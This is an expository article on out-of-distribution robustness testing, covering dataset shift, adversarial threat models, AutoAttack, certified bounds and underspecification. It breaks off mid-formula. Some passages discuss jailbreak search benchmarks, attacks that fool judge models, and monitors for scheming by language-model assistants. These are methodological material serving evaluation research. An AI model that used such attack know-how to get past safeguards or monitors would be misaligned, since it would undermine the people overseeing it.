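# Known unknowns in out-of-distribution robustness: testing for failures that are expected but cannot be specified in advance

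## Expected failures of unknown form: terms and distinctions

Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps performing acceptably on inputs or in situations that were absent from its training data or very rare in it. Almost every system in use encounters some. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a carmaker may fit a different camera, or chatbot users may start asking about a new law. Testers can name many such changes beforehand and check them one at a time. They are also confident that other changes will cause failures, but they cannot say what those changes will be. These failures are known unknowns, and they are hard to test for because a test normally starts from a description of what is being tested.

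Suppose a company trains an image classifier for road signs on photographs from one country, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 60", and the classifier does well there. The company then sells it to a carmaker in a second country.

### Distributions and how they shift

A distribution is the range of inputs a system meets, together with how often each occurs. The classifier's training distribution depends on which roads the company photographed, in which seasons and with which cameras. Its test distribution is whatever the testers photograph or simulate. Its deployment distribution is all the signs that cars in the second country will pass, together with how often they will pass each one. Nobody has a complete record of the deployment distribution, because most of it lies in the future.

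Write X for a photograph and Y for its correct label. In *Shift Happens* (2021), dataset shift means any change in the joint distribution of the two between an old setting and a new one:

P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X) · P(Y|X) and as P(Y) · P(X|Y), and most of the standard names for shifts record which factor has changed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sorts them by what changes and what stays stable, and each has a counterpart on the road:

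| Shift | What changes | What stays stable | Road signs in the second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the inputs | P(Y\|X) | More snow, dirtier signs, a different camera |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | P(Y), the class frequencies | P(X\|Y) | Level-crossing signs are ten times as common |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X), the relation between input and correct answer | Nothing in particular | A familiar-looking sign has another legal meaning |
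| Subpopulation shift | The mixture of groups | The task rule | More motorway signs, fewer village signs |

Under label shift, a developer can repair the classifier with Bayes' theorem by multiplying the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the classifier gives a blurred sign 0.7 for "60" and 0.3 for "80". The two limits were equally common in the home country, but in the second country four out of five such signs are 80s. The corrected probabilities are about 0.37 and 0.63, so the answer changes from "60" to "80" without retraining. This repair does not work under concept shift, because the relation between photograph and label has changed in a way the developer does not know. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example of concept shift in language, in which a word that used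 to signal negative sentiment becomes slang for something good.

The categories also overlap. Suppose every photograph is clear enough to determine its label. If level-crossing signs become more common, P(Y) and P(X) both change while P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) stay the same, so the change is both a label shift and a covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by requiring that covariate shift also change P(X|Y). It also separates global covariate shift, which affects the whole population, from local covariate shift, which affects only some regions of it. A new camera causes a global shift because it alters every photograph, while a province that repaints its signs causes a local shift, which alters only a few photographs and may barely change the country's average accuracy.

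Developers also can't always tell which kind of shift is coming. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), it can be impossible to know beforehand whether covariate shift, label shift or something in between has occurred, and estimates that assume covariate shift tend to differ conspicuously from those that assume label shift. Researchers keep adding new types as they need them in practice. The names help describe a shift that somebody has already noticed, but they are much less useful for predicting the next one.

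Zhao writes the cost of a shift as an extra term. If P is the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution and R(f) the average loss of a classifier f, then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

where Δ(f) is the price of moving from P to Q. A classifier with a tiny R_P can still have a large Δ: the new inputs may lie where the training data had nothing, the labels may follow a different rule, or the classifier may rely on a shortcut that worked only at home. Zhao illustrates the shortcut with a toy model. One feature determines the label everywhere, while a second, spurious feature agrees with the label with a probability that varies from place to place. If all warning signs at home have a yellow background, a classifier can score well by detecting yellow, and the home photographs contain no evidence that yellow is unreliable. The company could study its own data for years and not find this failure.

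### Three states of knowledge

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, told reporters that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He made the terms famous, but American aerospace engineers had already spoken of unknown unknowns for decades. The sign classifier has an example of each.

Fog of a stated density is a known known, even if the classifier performs terribly in it, because a tester can write down the whole procedure before starting. The tester can render fog that limits visibility to 50 metres over existing photographs, run the classifier and count the errors.

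A local change to the signs that nobody has listed is a known unknown. The testers have good reason to expect one, because countries design their signs separately, councils improvise temporary ones, and old signs stay up for decades. But the testers cannot say what the change will look like. If one of them suggests a second language under the word "stop", that change becomes a known known and somebody can test it the same afternoon. The testers expect other unlisted changes as strongly as before.

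An unknown unknown is a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Nobody can therefore give an example in advance, and examples appear only in accident reports and other histories.

*Measuring Robustness*, a card from a UK defence toolkit on AI ethics made in collaboration with the government laboratory Dstl, uses "known unknowns" in this sense. It discusses testing for an unknown future operating environment and says that specifics may be hard to predict but "the general uncertainties (known unknowns if you like) are clear". Michael Hind of IBM Research described the same problem at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in June 2021. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, he observed that testers of traditional software can often define the corner cases well, whereas the corner cases for machine learning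 are often ill-defined or unknown. Known attack types are closer to the traditional case, because a tester can write a threat model that specifies what an attacker can change, by how much, and what counts as success.

### Where the boundary falls

Whether a failure is known depends on how specifically it is described. "The classifier will make mistakes in the second country" covers every failure there, so at that level of detail none is an unknown unknown. If the description has to fix every pixel, nearly all failures are unknown, even those caused by fog, since a tester who stated the fog's density did not state which digits it would hide. The useful level of detail lies between these extremes, where a description is specific enough to produce test cases. "Fog that limits visibility to 50 metres" is specific enough, but "some local change to the signs" is not, because two testers working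 from that phrase would produce different photographs, and neither could claim that theirs represented what is on the roads.

It also depends on who is describing. The second country's road authority keeps a catalogue of its signs, so a variant that surprises the company may be routine to the authority. An evaluator can create such a gap on purpose, by choosing a change it can specify exactly and hiding it from the developers. The change is then a known known to the evaluator. To developers who have heard that some change is coming it is a known unknown, and to developers who have heard nothing it may be an unknown unknown. Any claim that a test covers "unknown" conditions is therefore incomplete until it names the people to whom they were unknown. (Car-safety engineers draw a related line in ISO 21448, which sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.)

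### Two other meanings in machine learning

Much of the machine-learning literature defines "known unknown" in terms of a model's confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) follows earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in defining a known unknown as an input on which the model errs with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one on which it errs with high confidence. In the paper's example, a classifier whose training images show only black dogs and only white and brown cats labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because colour separated the classes perfectly in training. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines known unknowns almost identically, as unknown instances that a model cannot predict confidently.

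This usage does not depend on what the tester foresaw, so a failure can be a known unknown in either sense without being one in the other. Fog may lower the classifier's confidence, which makes its errors known unknowns for Lakkaraju and colleagues even though the tester stated the fog's density. A repainted sign may get a confident wrong label, which makes the error an unknown unknown for them even though the tester expected something of the kind. Anyone who had looked through the training images could have predicted the failure on the white dog.

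Low confidence should not be treated as equivalent to unfamiliarity, partly because of how many classifiers compute confidence. They end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one across the classes in training. If the second country has a sign for which the home country had no class, the softmax still divides the whole probability among the home country's classes, and one of them can receive a high probability. Zhao describes these probabilities as relative scores among known classes, which need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

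The other meaning comes from open-set recognition, where a classifier has to sort inputs into the classes in its training data and reject inputs from any other class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) uses Rumsfeld's phrase to describe four categories of class. Known known classes have labelled training samples. Known unknown classes consist of labelled negatives, which are samples the developer has marked as belonging to none of the classes of interest. Training on them gives a model with an explicit "other" class. Unknown known classes have no training samples but do have side-information, such as a written description. Unknown unknown classes have neither training samples nor side-information.

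For the sign classifier, a known unknown class would be a folder of advertising boards and shop fronts labeled "other". The company has those images and trains on them, so they differ from an unlisted change to the signs. The terms vary even within this literature. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) again uses "known unknown classes" for negatives such as background images, but it uses "unknown known" for test-time samples of familiar classes.

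Geng and colleagues also give a measure of how open a recognition problem is. With C_TR the set of classes in training and C_TE the set in testing,

O* = 1 − √( 2|C_TR| / (|C_TR| + |C_TE|) )

If the company trains on 40 classes of sign and the test contains 60, O* is about 0.11. If the two sets are the same, it is zero. The formula is useful for comparing experiments, but it helps little with the road-sign problem, because someone must already have counted the classes in the test and only whole classes count. A stop sign with new lettering is still in the stop-sign class, so it doesn't increase O*, even if the classifier gets it wrong.

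### How safety benchmarks divide

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare systems, and placed each in a matrix with two axes, awareness and understanding. Awareness is whether people are conscious of a risk. Understanding is whether they have empirical knowledge of it or have verified how it leads to failure.

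| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 (81%) | Toxic output in response to established prompts |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 (16%) | Searches for new jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 (2%) | Distribution shift; test data that leaked into training |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 (1%) | Herding among interacting agents |

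Their known unknowns are close to the road-sign sense of the term. GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, two of the 33, generate new attacks within a category of harm that evaluators already expect, much as a tester might look for new variants of a road sign.

Yu and colleagues, however, classify distribution shift as an "unknown known", because machine-learning researchers have documented it thoroughly but safety benchmarks mostly leave it out. Their example is CARNOVEL, which tests driving systems in unfamiliar scenes. The classification concerns the phenomenon as a whole, and researchers do understand that performance falls when data change. The testers of the road-sign classifier understand that too, but they still do not know which change is coming. The same benchmark can therefore count as an unknown known for Yu and colleagues and also deal with known unknowns in the sense of the road-sign example.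 Their label is also slightly odd, since anyone who builds a benchmark for distribution shift is aware of distribution shift, so "not aware" makes sense only as a description of the surrounding safety-testing field.

The count of five also needs care because of how Yu and colleagues searched for benchmarks. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with words such as safety, alignment, fairness, bias and adversarial. Neither "robustness" nor "distribution shift" was a search term, so they would have missed a shift benchmark whose abstract used none of the listed words. The count suggests how rarely shift appears under the heading of safety, but it does not estimate how many shift benchmarks exist. The reviewers also stopped at 210 because further benchmarks had ceased to show new patterns, so the percentages describe a sample. Neither the search terms nor the stopping point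 easily explains why known knowns outnumber everything else by more than four to one, or why 186 of the 210 benchmarks use fixed, predefined data.

### Language models and agents

To call an input out-of-distribution, a tester needs a reference distribution to compare it with. The sign company can check its folder of photographs, but developers of large language models train them on vast collections of web text and often do not disclose the contents. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry for this reason. A tester who invents a bizarre prompt cannot rule out that the training data includes a similar forum post.

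Researchers have found ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to train a small model on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. The model has therefore had essentially no exposure to typos. The paper then introduces a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of words, and that percentage sets the size of the shift. This method gives excellent control, but it has only been applied here to a toy model.

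Another way is to audit the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) describes the property that was supposed to make each test set unusual, such as scheming by the assistant, and uses a judge model to look for it in the test and training conversations. For the four test sets tabulated, the judge found the property in 98 to 100% of the test conversations and 0.1 to 4% of the training conversations. The paper attributes most of the training matches to errors by the judge. The training conversations came from two sets, one for a guard model and one for supervised fine-tuning, so the result holds only relative to those two.

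If a company publishes nothing about its training data, outsiders cannot even audit the data for overlap with a test set. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, therefore relies on evidence from models whose training data are open. It estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of these models, the training data overlap by no more than 5% with a related set of unusual images. From this it argues that its own test set is out-of-distribution for closed models too. That is a reasonable guess, though it assumes that closed models' training data resemble the open collections.

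Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, chose a narrower reference, the prompts on which developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions. They note that earlier robustness evaluations of language models mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. From a large log of real prompts to OpenAI models, they built 192 pairs of training and evaluation settings that differed in time, user group or place. They fine-tuned small open models on data from each training setting, then compared their answers in the evaluation setting with those of a model trained on data from that setting. With GPT-4o as judge, the models from the training setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average. This shows that their training data were less useful than data from the evaluation setting, but it is not a failure rate, because an answer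 can lose to a better one and still be acceptable.

Agents, systems that use a language model to take actions through software tools, pose an additional difficulty because their actions partly determine the deployment distribution. What an agent encounters next depends on what it has just done, such as the file it wrote, the page it opened or the error message it provoked. Two agents that start from the same task can therefore be in quite different situations twenty steps later. Zhao describes a similar effect in training on human preferences, where the model comes to produce responses unlike those that people originally rated. Improving an agent may therefore change the distribution it will encounter, and a log of what the previous version encountered is only an approximate guide to what the new one will encounter.

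## Testing against a known attack type

Testers avoid most of these difficulties when they know exactly what kind of change to expect. The best-studied case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err. An attacker might alter a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels it "speed limit 60". To test for such errors, a tester specifies which changes an attacker may make (the threat model), searches those changes for one that causes an error on each input, and counts the inputs for which the search finds none.

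### The threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or a particular one, such as making the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Evaluators usually assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights, because a company cannot count on keeping its design secret. An attack with this access is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box.

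The attack budget ε limits the attacker's capabilities. Under the most common kind of limit, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every value in an image but none of them by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by eight steps. The permitted changes form a set:

S(ε) = { δ : |δ_j| ≤ ε for every value j in the image }

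*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. If the original photograph shows a stop sign, so does every altered version in the set, and any other label is an error.

The size of the budget is a convention, and some researchers dispute it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats. They defend this threat model mainly for its precision, and they expect a classifier that fails against small pixel changes to fail against more realistic attacks too.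 Precision also makes a claim refutable, which "our classifier is robust" is not. A single photograph can refute "no change of up to 8/255 alters the label of any photograph in this set".

### The search and the count

Random changes are a poor way to look for rare errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Most attacks therefore use the classifier's gradients, which measure how its loss would change with a small change in each pixel value.

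The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in S(ε) and computes the gradient of the loss on the correct label. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any value that has gone past ε to the limit. The tester repeats these steps from the new point, often a hundred times or more, and checks whether the model's label has changed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) also describes a search for the smallest change that causes an error. This gives a distance for each photograph, which the tester can sort to read off the result for every budget at once.

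Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier f gets right under every permitted change. For n test photographs x_i with correct labels y_i,

RA(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every δ in S(ε) }

where # counts the photographs that meet the condition. Making no change is always an option for the attacker, so a photograph that the classifier gets wrong to begin with counts as a failure, and RA(0) is ordinary accuracy. The two can be very far apart. RobustBench's current CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes a classifier with ordinary training for reference. Its ordinary accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%.

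### Why a larger budget is never easier

Take two budgets with ε₁ < ε₂. If no value in a change exceeds ε₁, none exceeds ε₂ either, so

S(ε₁) ⊆ S(ε₂)

Suppose a photograph survives every change in S(ε₂). It has then survived every change in S(ε₁) as well, because those changes are among the ones in the larger set. So the photographs that survive the larger budget are a subset of those that survive the smaller one, and

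RA(ε₂) ≤ RA(ε₁)

The argument does not depend on any facts about the classifier, so progressivity holds in its strongest form, with the same order of difficulty for every classifier, including ones not yet built.

The figures below are invented. They show what a company might find if it tested the road-sign classifier at three budgets with a weak search.

| Budget | True robust accuracy (invented) | Measured robust accuracy (invented) |
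|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90% | 91% |
| 4/255 | 75% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 84% |

The true figures fall as the budget grows, but the measured figure rises from 80% to 84% between the last two budgets. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the company knows that its search failed at 8/255, even without knowing the true figure. Without running another attack, it can also tell that robust accuracy there is at most 80%, because the changes that defeated 20% of the photographs at 4/255 are also allowed at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing budgets in this way. They also recommend checking that an attack with no limit succeeds every time, since the attacker can then replace the photograph with one of another sign.

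The order applies only to budgets, so two classifiers can rank differently at different budgets. A second classifier with true accuracies of 85%, 78% and 60% would be worse than the first at 2/255 and better at the other two budgets. The order also doesn't extend from one type of attack to another. Besides 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, Croce and colleagues use a budget of 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value). Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, which is over the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ one. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so the derivation gives no reason to call either attack harder, even though both are exactly defined.

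### Why measured accuracy is an upper bound

A search that finds an error proves that the model is not robust on that photograph, but a search that finds none proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than the true figure. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ideal attack, which is the worst change in the allowed set, from the attack procedure actually run.

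The gap can be large. *SDM* (2026) compares several attacks on a defended classifier at six increasing budgets. In one set of results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the success rate of the older C&W attack levels off at 89.03%. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reaches 99.96%. A tester who had only C&W would conclude that about one photograph in nine survives the largest budget, but with APGD only four in ten thousand do. Yet at the smallest budget C&W does slightly better, 63.18% against 61.20%, so using the attack with the best reputation is not enough. It is safer to run several attacks and count a photograph as a failure if any of them succeeds.

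Small cuts to the test also raise measured accuracy, but by less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computing time by leaving out one attack from a standard set and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same classifiers.

### Adaptive attacks and standard suites

Defences can also make a search fail without making the classifier more robust. If a defence makes the gradients useless, for example by rounding the pixel values, PGD no longer has a direction to follow, but the harmful changes are still in the set and another method may find them. This problem, called gradient masking, spoiled many early evaluations. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge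 of it and restricted only by the threat model.

Developers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often did it badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a problem for anyone who wants a standard test.

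AutoAttack, from the same year, automates as much of the testing as possible. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the photographs that the classifier still gets right. Two are forms of APGD with different loss functions, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings and accepts only classifiers on which such attacks ought to work, which excludes those that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. The software also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers the measured accuracy by more than 0.2% after the gradient attacks, because an attack with less information should not succeed where they failed.

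Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, but this was still too high, because rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%.

AutoAttack is still the usual tool. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls it the de facto gold standard but proposes a separate attack for defences that add dummy classes. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard now has 99 entries. A well-known classifier from 2018 scores 44.04%, and the leader, from 2024, scores 73.71%. The best score on CIFAR-100 is only 42.66%. Adaptive attacks still change the rankings. The second-place entry on CIFAR-10 would be first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry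 fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The standard suite produces comparable figures, but someone still has to examine each unusual defence individually. The threat model defines exactly what would count as a successful attack.

### Certified bounds

A tester can also approach true robust accuracy from below, by proving that no change in the set causes an error. Doing this exactly for every photograph is infeasible for large networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known method can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

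Cheaper methods settle for proving less. One is to build a network whose scores can change only so fast. Suppose that when the input moves by some ℓ2 distance, the vector of class scores moves by at most L times that distance. Then no change shorter than

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

can alter the label. If L is 1 and the classifier scores a photograph 3.1 for "stop" and 1.7 for the runner-up, r is about 0.99. The tester gets this guarantee from a single run of the network. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and for which r is at least ε, and it is a lower bound:

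certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

The two bounds can be nearly equal. RobustBench lists one small network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the search missed successful attacks on at most 0.4% of the test inputs. But that network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%, which is too low for use in a car. Certification also used to be confined to small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies it to networks with one to two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

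A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong label can also have a large radius. Carlini and colleagues add that the certificate covers only the photographs in the test. It also covers only the changes in the set, so the road-sign company can't use a certificate against small pixel changes to judge robustness to a new typeface.

### What the specification supplies

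A threat model with a budget gives the tester four things, and an unlisted change to the signs takes most of them away.

| What the specification supplies | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | An unlisted change to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| A set to search | S(8/255), with an exact boundary | Only the examples testers think of |
| A stopping rule | A proof, or further search that finds no more errors | None for the changes outside the list |
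| An order of difficulty | S(4/255) lies inside S(8/255) | No budget, so no nested sets |
| A basis for comparison | Every classifier faces the same set | Every classifier can face the same photographs, but their choice affects the ranking |

The stopping rule for attacks is rough. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps and checking whether the success rate rises. If it doesn't, the search has probably gone on long enough, although the success rate would also level off if gradient masking had disabled the search. There isn't even a rough rule for the unlisted change. Suppose the company photographs 200 improvised signs and finds no errors, then photographs 200 more and again finds none. It has learned something about the sort of signs it looked for, but it can't say how much of the unlisted variety remains untested, because nobody has said what that variety includes.

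The company can still compare two classifiers by running both on the same 400 photographs and counting their mistakes, but another tester with different photographs might get the opposite result. The company usually still has a failure criterion too, since a stop sign with strange lettering should still be labeled "stop". It loses that criterion only under concept shift, when a sign's meaning changes.

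Some attack types are only partly specified. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) considers, for example, the set of images that a human eye could not tell from the original. This definition includes some changes and excludes others, but only approximate attacks exist for such a set, so the paper tries to bound how often an imperfect attacker succeeds.

If robustness to one attack type carried over to the rest, being unable to specify an attack in advance would matter less. There is some evidence of a wider benefit. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classifiers with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on images from other sources. However, the more robust classifiers often had higher ordinary accuracy as well, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of robustness. Results are much worse on unforeseen attacks,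 for which ImageNet-UA is a benchmark. Dai and colleagues tested defences on a wide range of attack types, including ones the defences had not prepared for, and report that the best approach had a robust accuracy of 3.30% against its worst type. This figure is a poor guide to average performance, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Dai and colleagues doubt that one model can withstand every current and future attack type, so they call for defences that developers can update quickly when a new one appears.

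### Language models have no natural budget

The contrast between known attacks and unknown shifts is much weaker for language models. A tester can name an attack type, such as the jailbreak, without being able to state which prompts belong to it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has set the field back. In an image test, the altered photograph has to stay close to the original. In tests of language models, researchers almost always allow any input, since any prompt might elicit a harmful answer. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an image test trivial because the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong.

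This makes defences harder to compare. If one developer reports that a defence stops 95% of jailbreaks and another reports 90%, the first may have faced weaker attackers. With images, both developers could have quoted robust accuracy at 8/255.

Testers could still impose a budget, such as a limit on the number of attempts or the length of a prompt. This would bring back the nested sets. An attacker allowed 100 attempts can do everything it could do in 10, so an ideal attacker's success cannot fall as the limit rises. But in an image test, ε also keeps the correct answer fixed, and limits on attempts or length do not. Inserting the word "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for, while rewriting the whole prompt may preserve its meaning. Such a budget therefore ranks attackers by effort, but the tester still needs another way to decide which answers are failures.

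Rando and colleagues find that decision difficult too. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and a model that merely repeats harmful text on request has produced it without revealing any new weakness. Evaluators often use another language model as a judge, but an attack may fool both the judge and the target model. A developer could even build the same judge into the defence and block everything it flags, which would guarantee the defence a perfect score.

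The search is also weaker. Text consists of separate words or fragments, so an attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that PGD makes to pixels, and Rando and colleagues reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. As with images, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, but there is less reason to think the bound is tight. Certificates are mostly unavailable, because proving a claim about every permitted change requires defining which changes are permitted.

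Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. One is that these problems are hard because they are real, whereas small pixel changes were always a toy problem. Another is that jailbreaks may be simpler in principle, because the developer has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, while an image classifier has to choose the right class each time. The second objection has some force where everyone agrees on what the behaviour is. Such agreement would make failures easier to recognise, but it would not give the tester a bounded set to search. Rando and colleagues recommend narrower, formally defined problems for researchers who want to measure scientific progress. They still see value in demonstrating attacks on ill-defined problems where the potential harm is clear and immediate.

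## Why no fixed test set can represent every possible shift

The road-sign company can't list every change to the signs, but it could photograph as many kinds as it can find and test every new classifier on those photographs. A bigger collection will catch more failures, but it still won't represent every possible shift, because many classifiers fit the same training data equally well, and which of them is robust depends on the shift that occurs.

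### Two classifiers that agree at home

Suppose every warning sign in the home country is a yellow triangle, and no other sign there is yellow or triangular. Classifier A recognises warnings by their shape and classifier B by their colour. They give the same answer on every home photograph and disagree only on a region R of inputs that never occur at home, such as white triangles and yellow diamonds.

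If the second country prints its warnings on white triangles, as Germany does, A gets them all right and B misses them all. If it prints them on yellow diamonds, as the United States does, the results are reversed. The home photographs contain no evidence about which country comes next. People may find shape the obvious feature to use because they have seen other countries' signs.

Let q be the share of the new photographs that fall in R, and let a be the share of those on which A is right and B is wrong. On the rest of R, B is right and A is wrong. Then

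accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = q(2a − 1)

In the training distribution, q is zero and a is undefined. A test of 300 white triangles and 100 yellow diamonds sets q to 1 and a to 0.75, so A scores 75% and B scores 25%. If the test instead has 100 white triangles and 300 yellow diamonds, A scores 25% and B scores 75%.

The tester could require a classifier to classify both kinds of sign correctly, which would rule out A and B and leave one that reads the pictogram. But two classifiers that read pictograms may still disagree about something missing from the larger test, such as an electronic sign that draws the pictogram in dots of light. Each addition to the test settles one disagreement but leaves others untested.

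Any robustness score therefore depends on an assumed set of shifts. For an average, the assumption is a list of shifts s with weights w_s that sum to one:

score(f) = Σ w_s · accuracy of f under s

Leaving a shift out of a test set gives it a weight of zero. Weighting the included shifts equally is also an assumption, even if the tester does it only for convenience. A worst-case score doesn't require weights, but it still depends on which shifts are included. *Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* defines an algorithm as successful if no available classifier has a lower worst-case loss over a stated set of environments, so the same algorithm may fail if the set changes.

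### Identical training, different failures

A and B are invented, but ordinary training produces pairs like them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. To find such models, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more data, varying only how the fine-tuning started. They tested every copy on ordinary images, on images corrupted at the highest strength, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations in percentage points.

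| Test | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, deviation | BiT, mean | BiT, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Two ResNet-50s, one two standard deviations below the mean on pixelated images and the other two above, would score about 15% and 25%, although the ordinary test does not distinguish between them. A model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on a corruption, nor did its score on one corruption reliably predict its score on another. All the 95% confidence intervals for these correlations included zero, though with so few models the intervals are wide and a weak correlation may exist. The seed's effect also depends on the shift, and a tester who had tried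 only brightness would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The models' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and accuracy) on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the extra variation was still statistically significant after allowing for the small sample (p = 0.007).

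Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. In the early stages infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so β = 0.4 with D = 10 and β = 1.3 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.3 a day, and early case counts can't distinguish them. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

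1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

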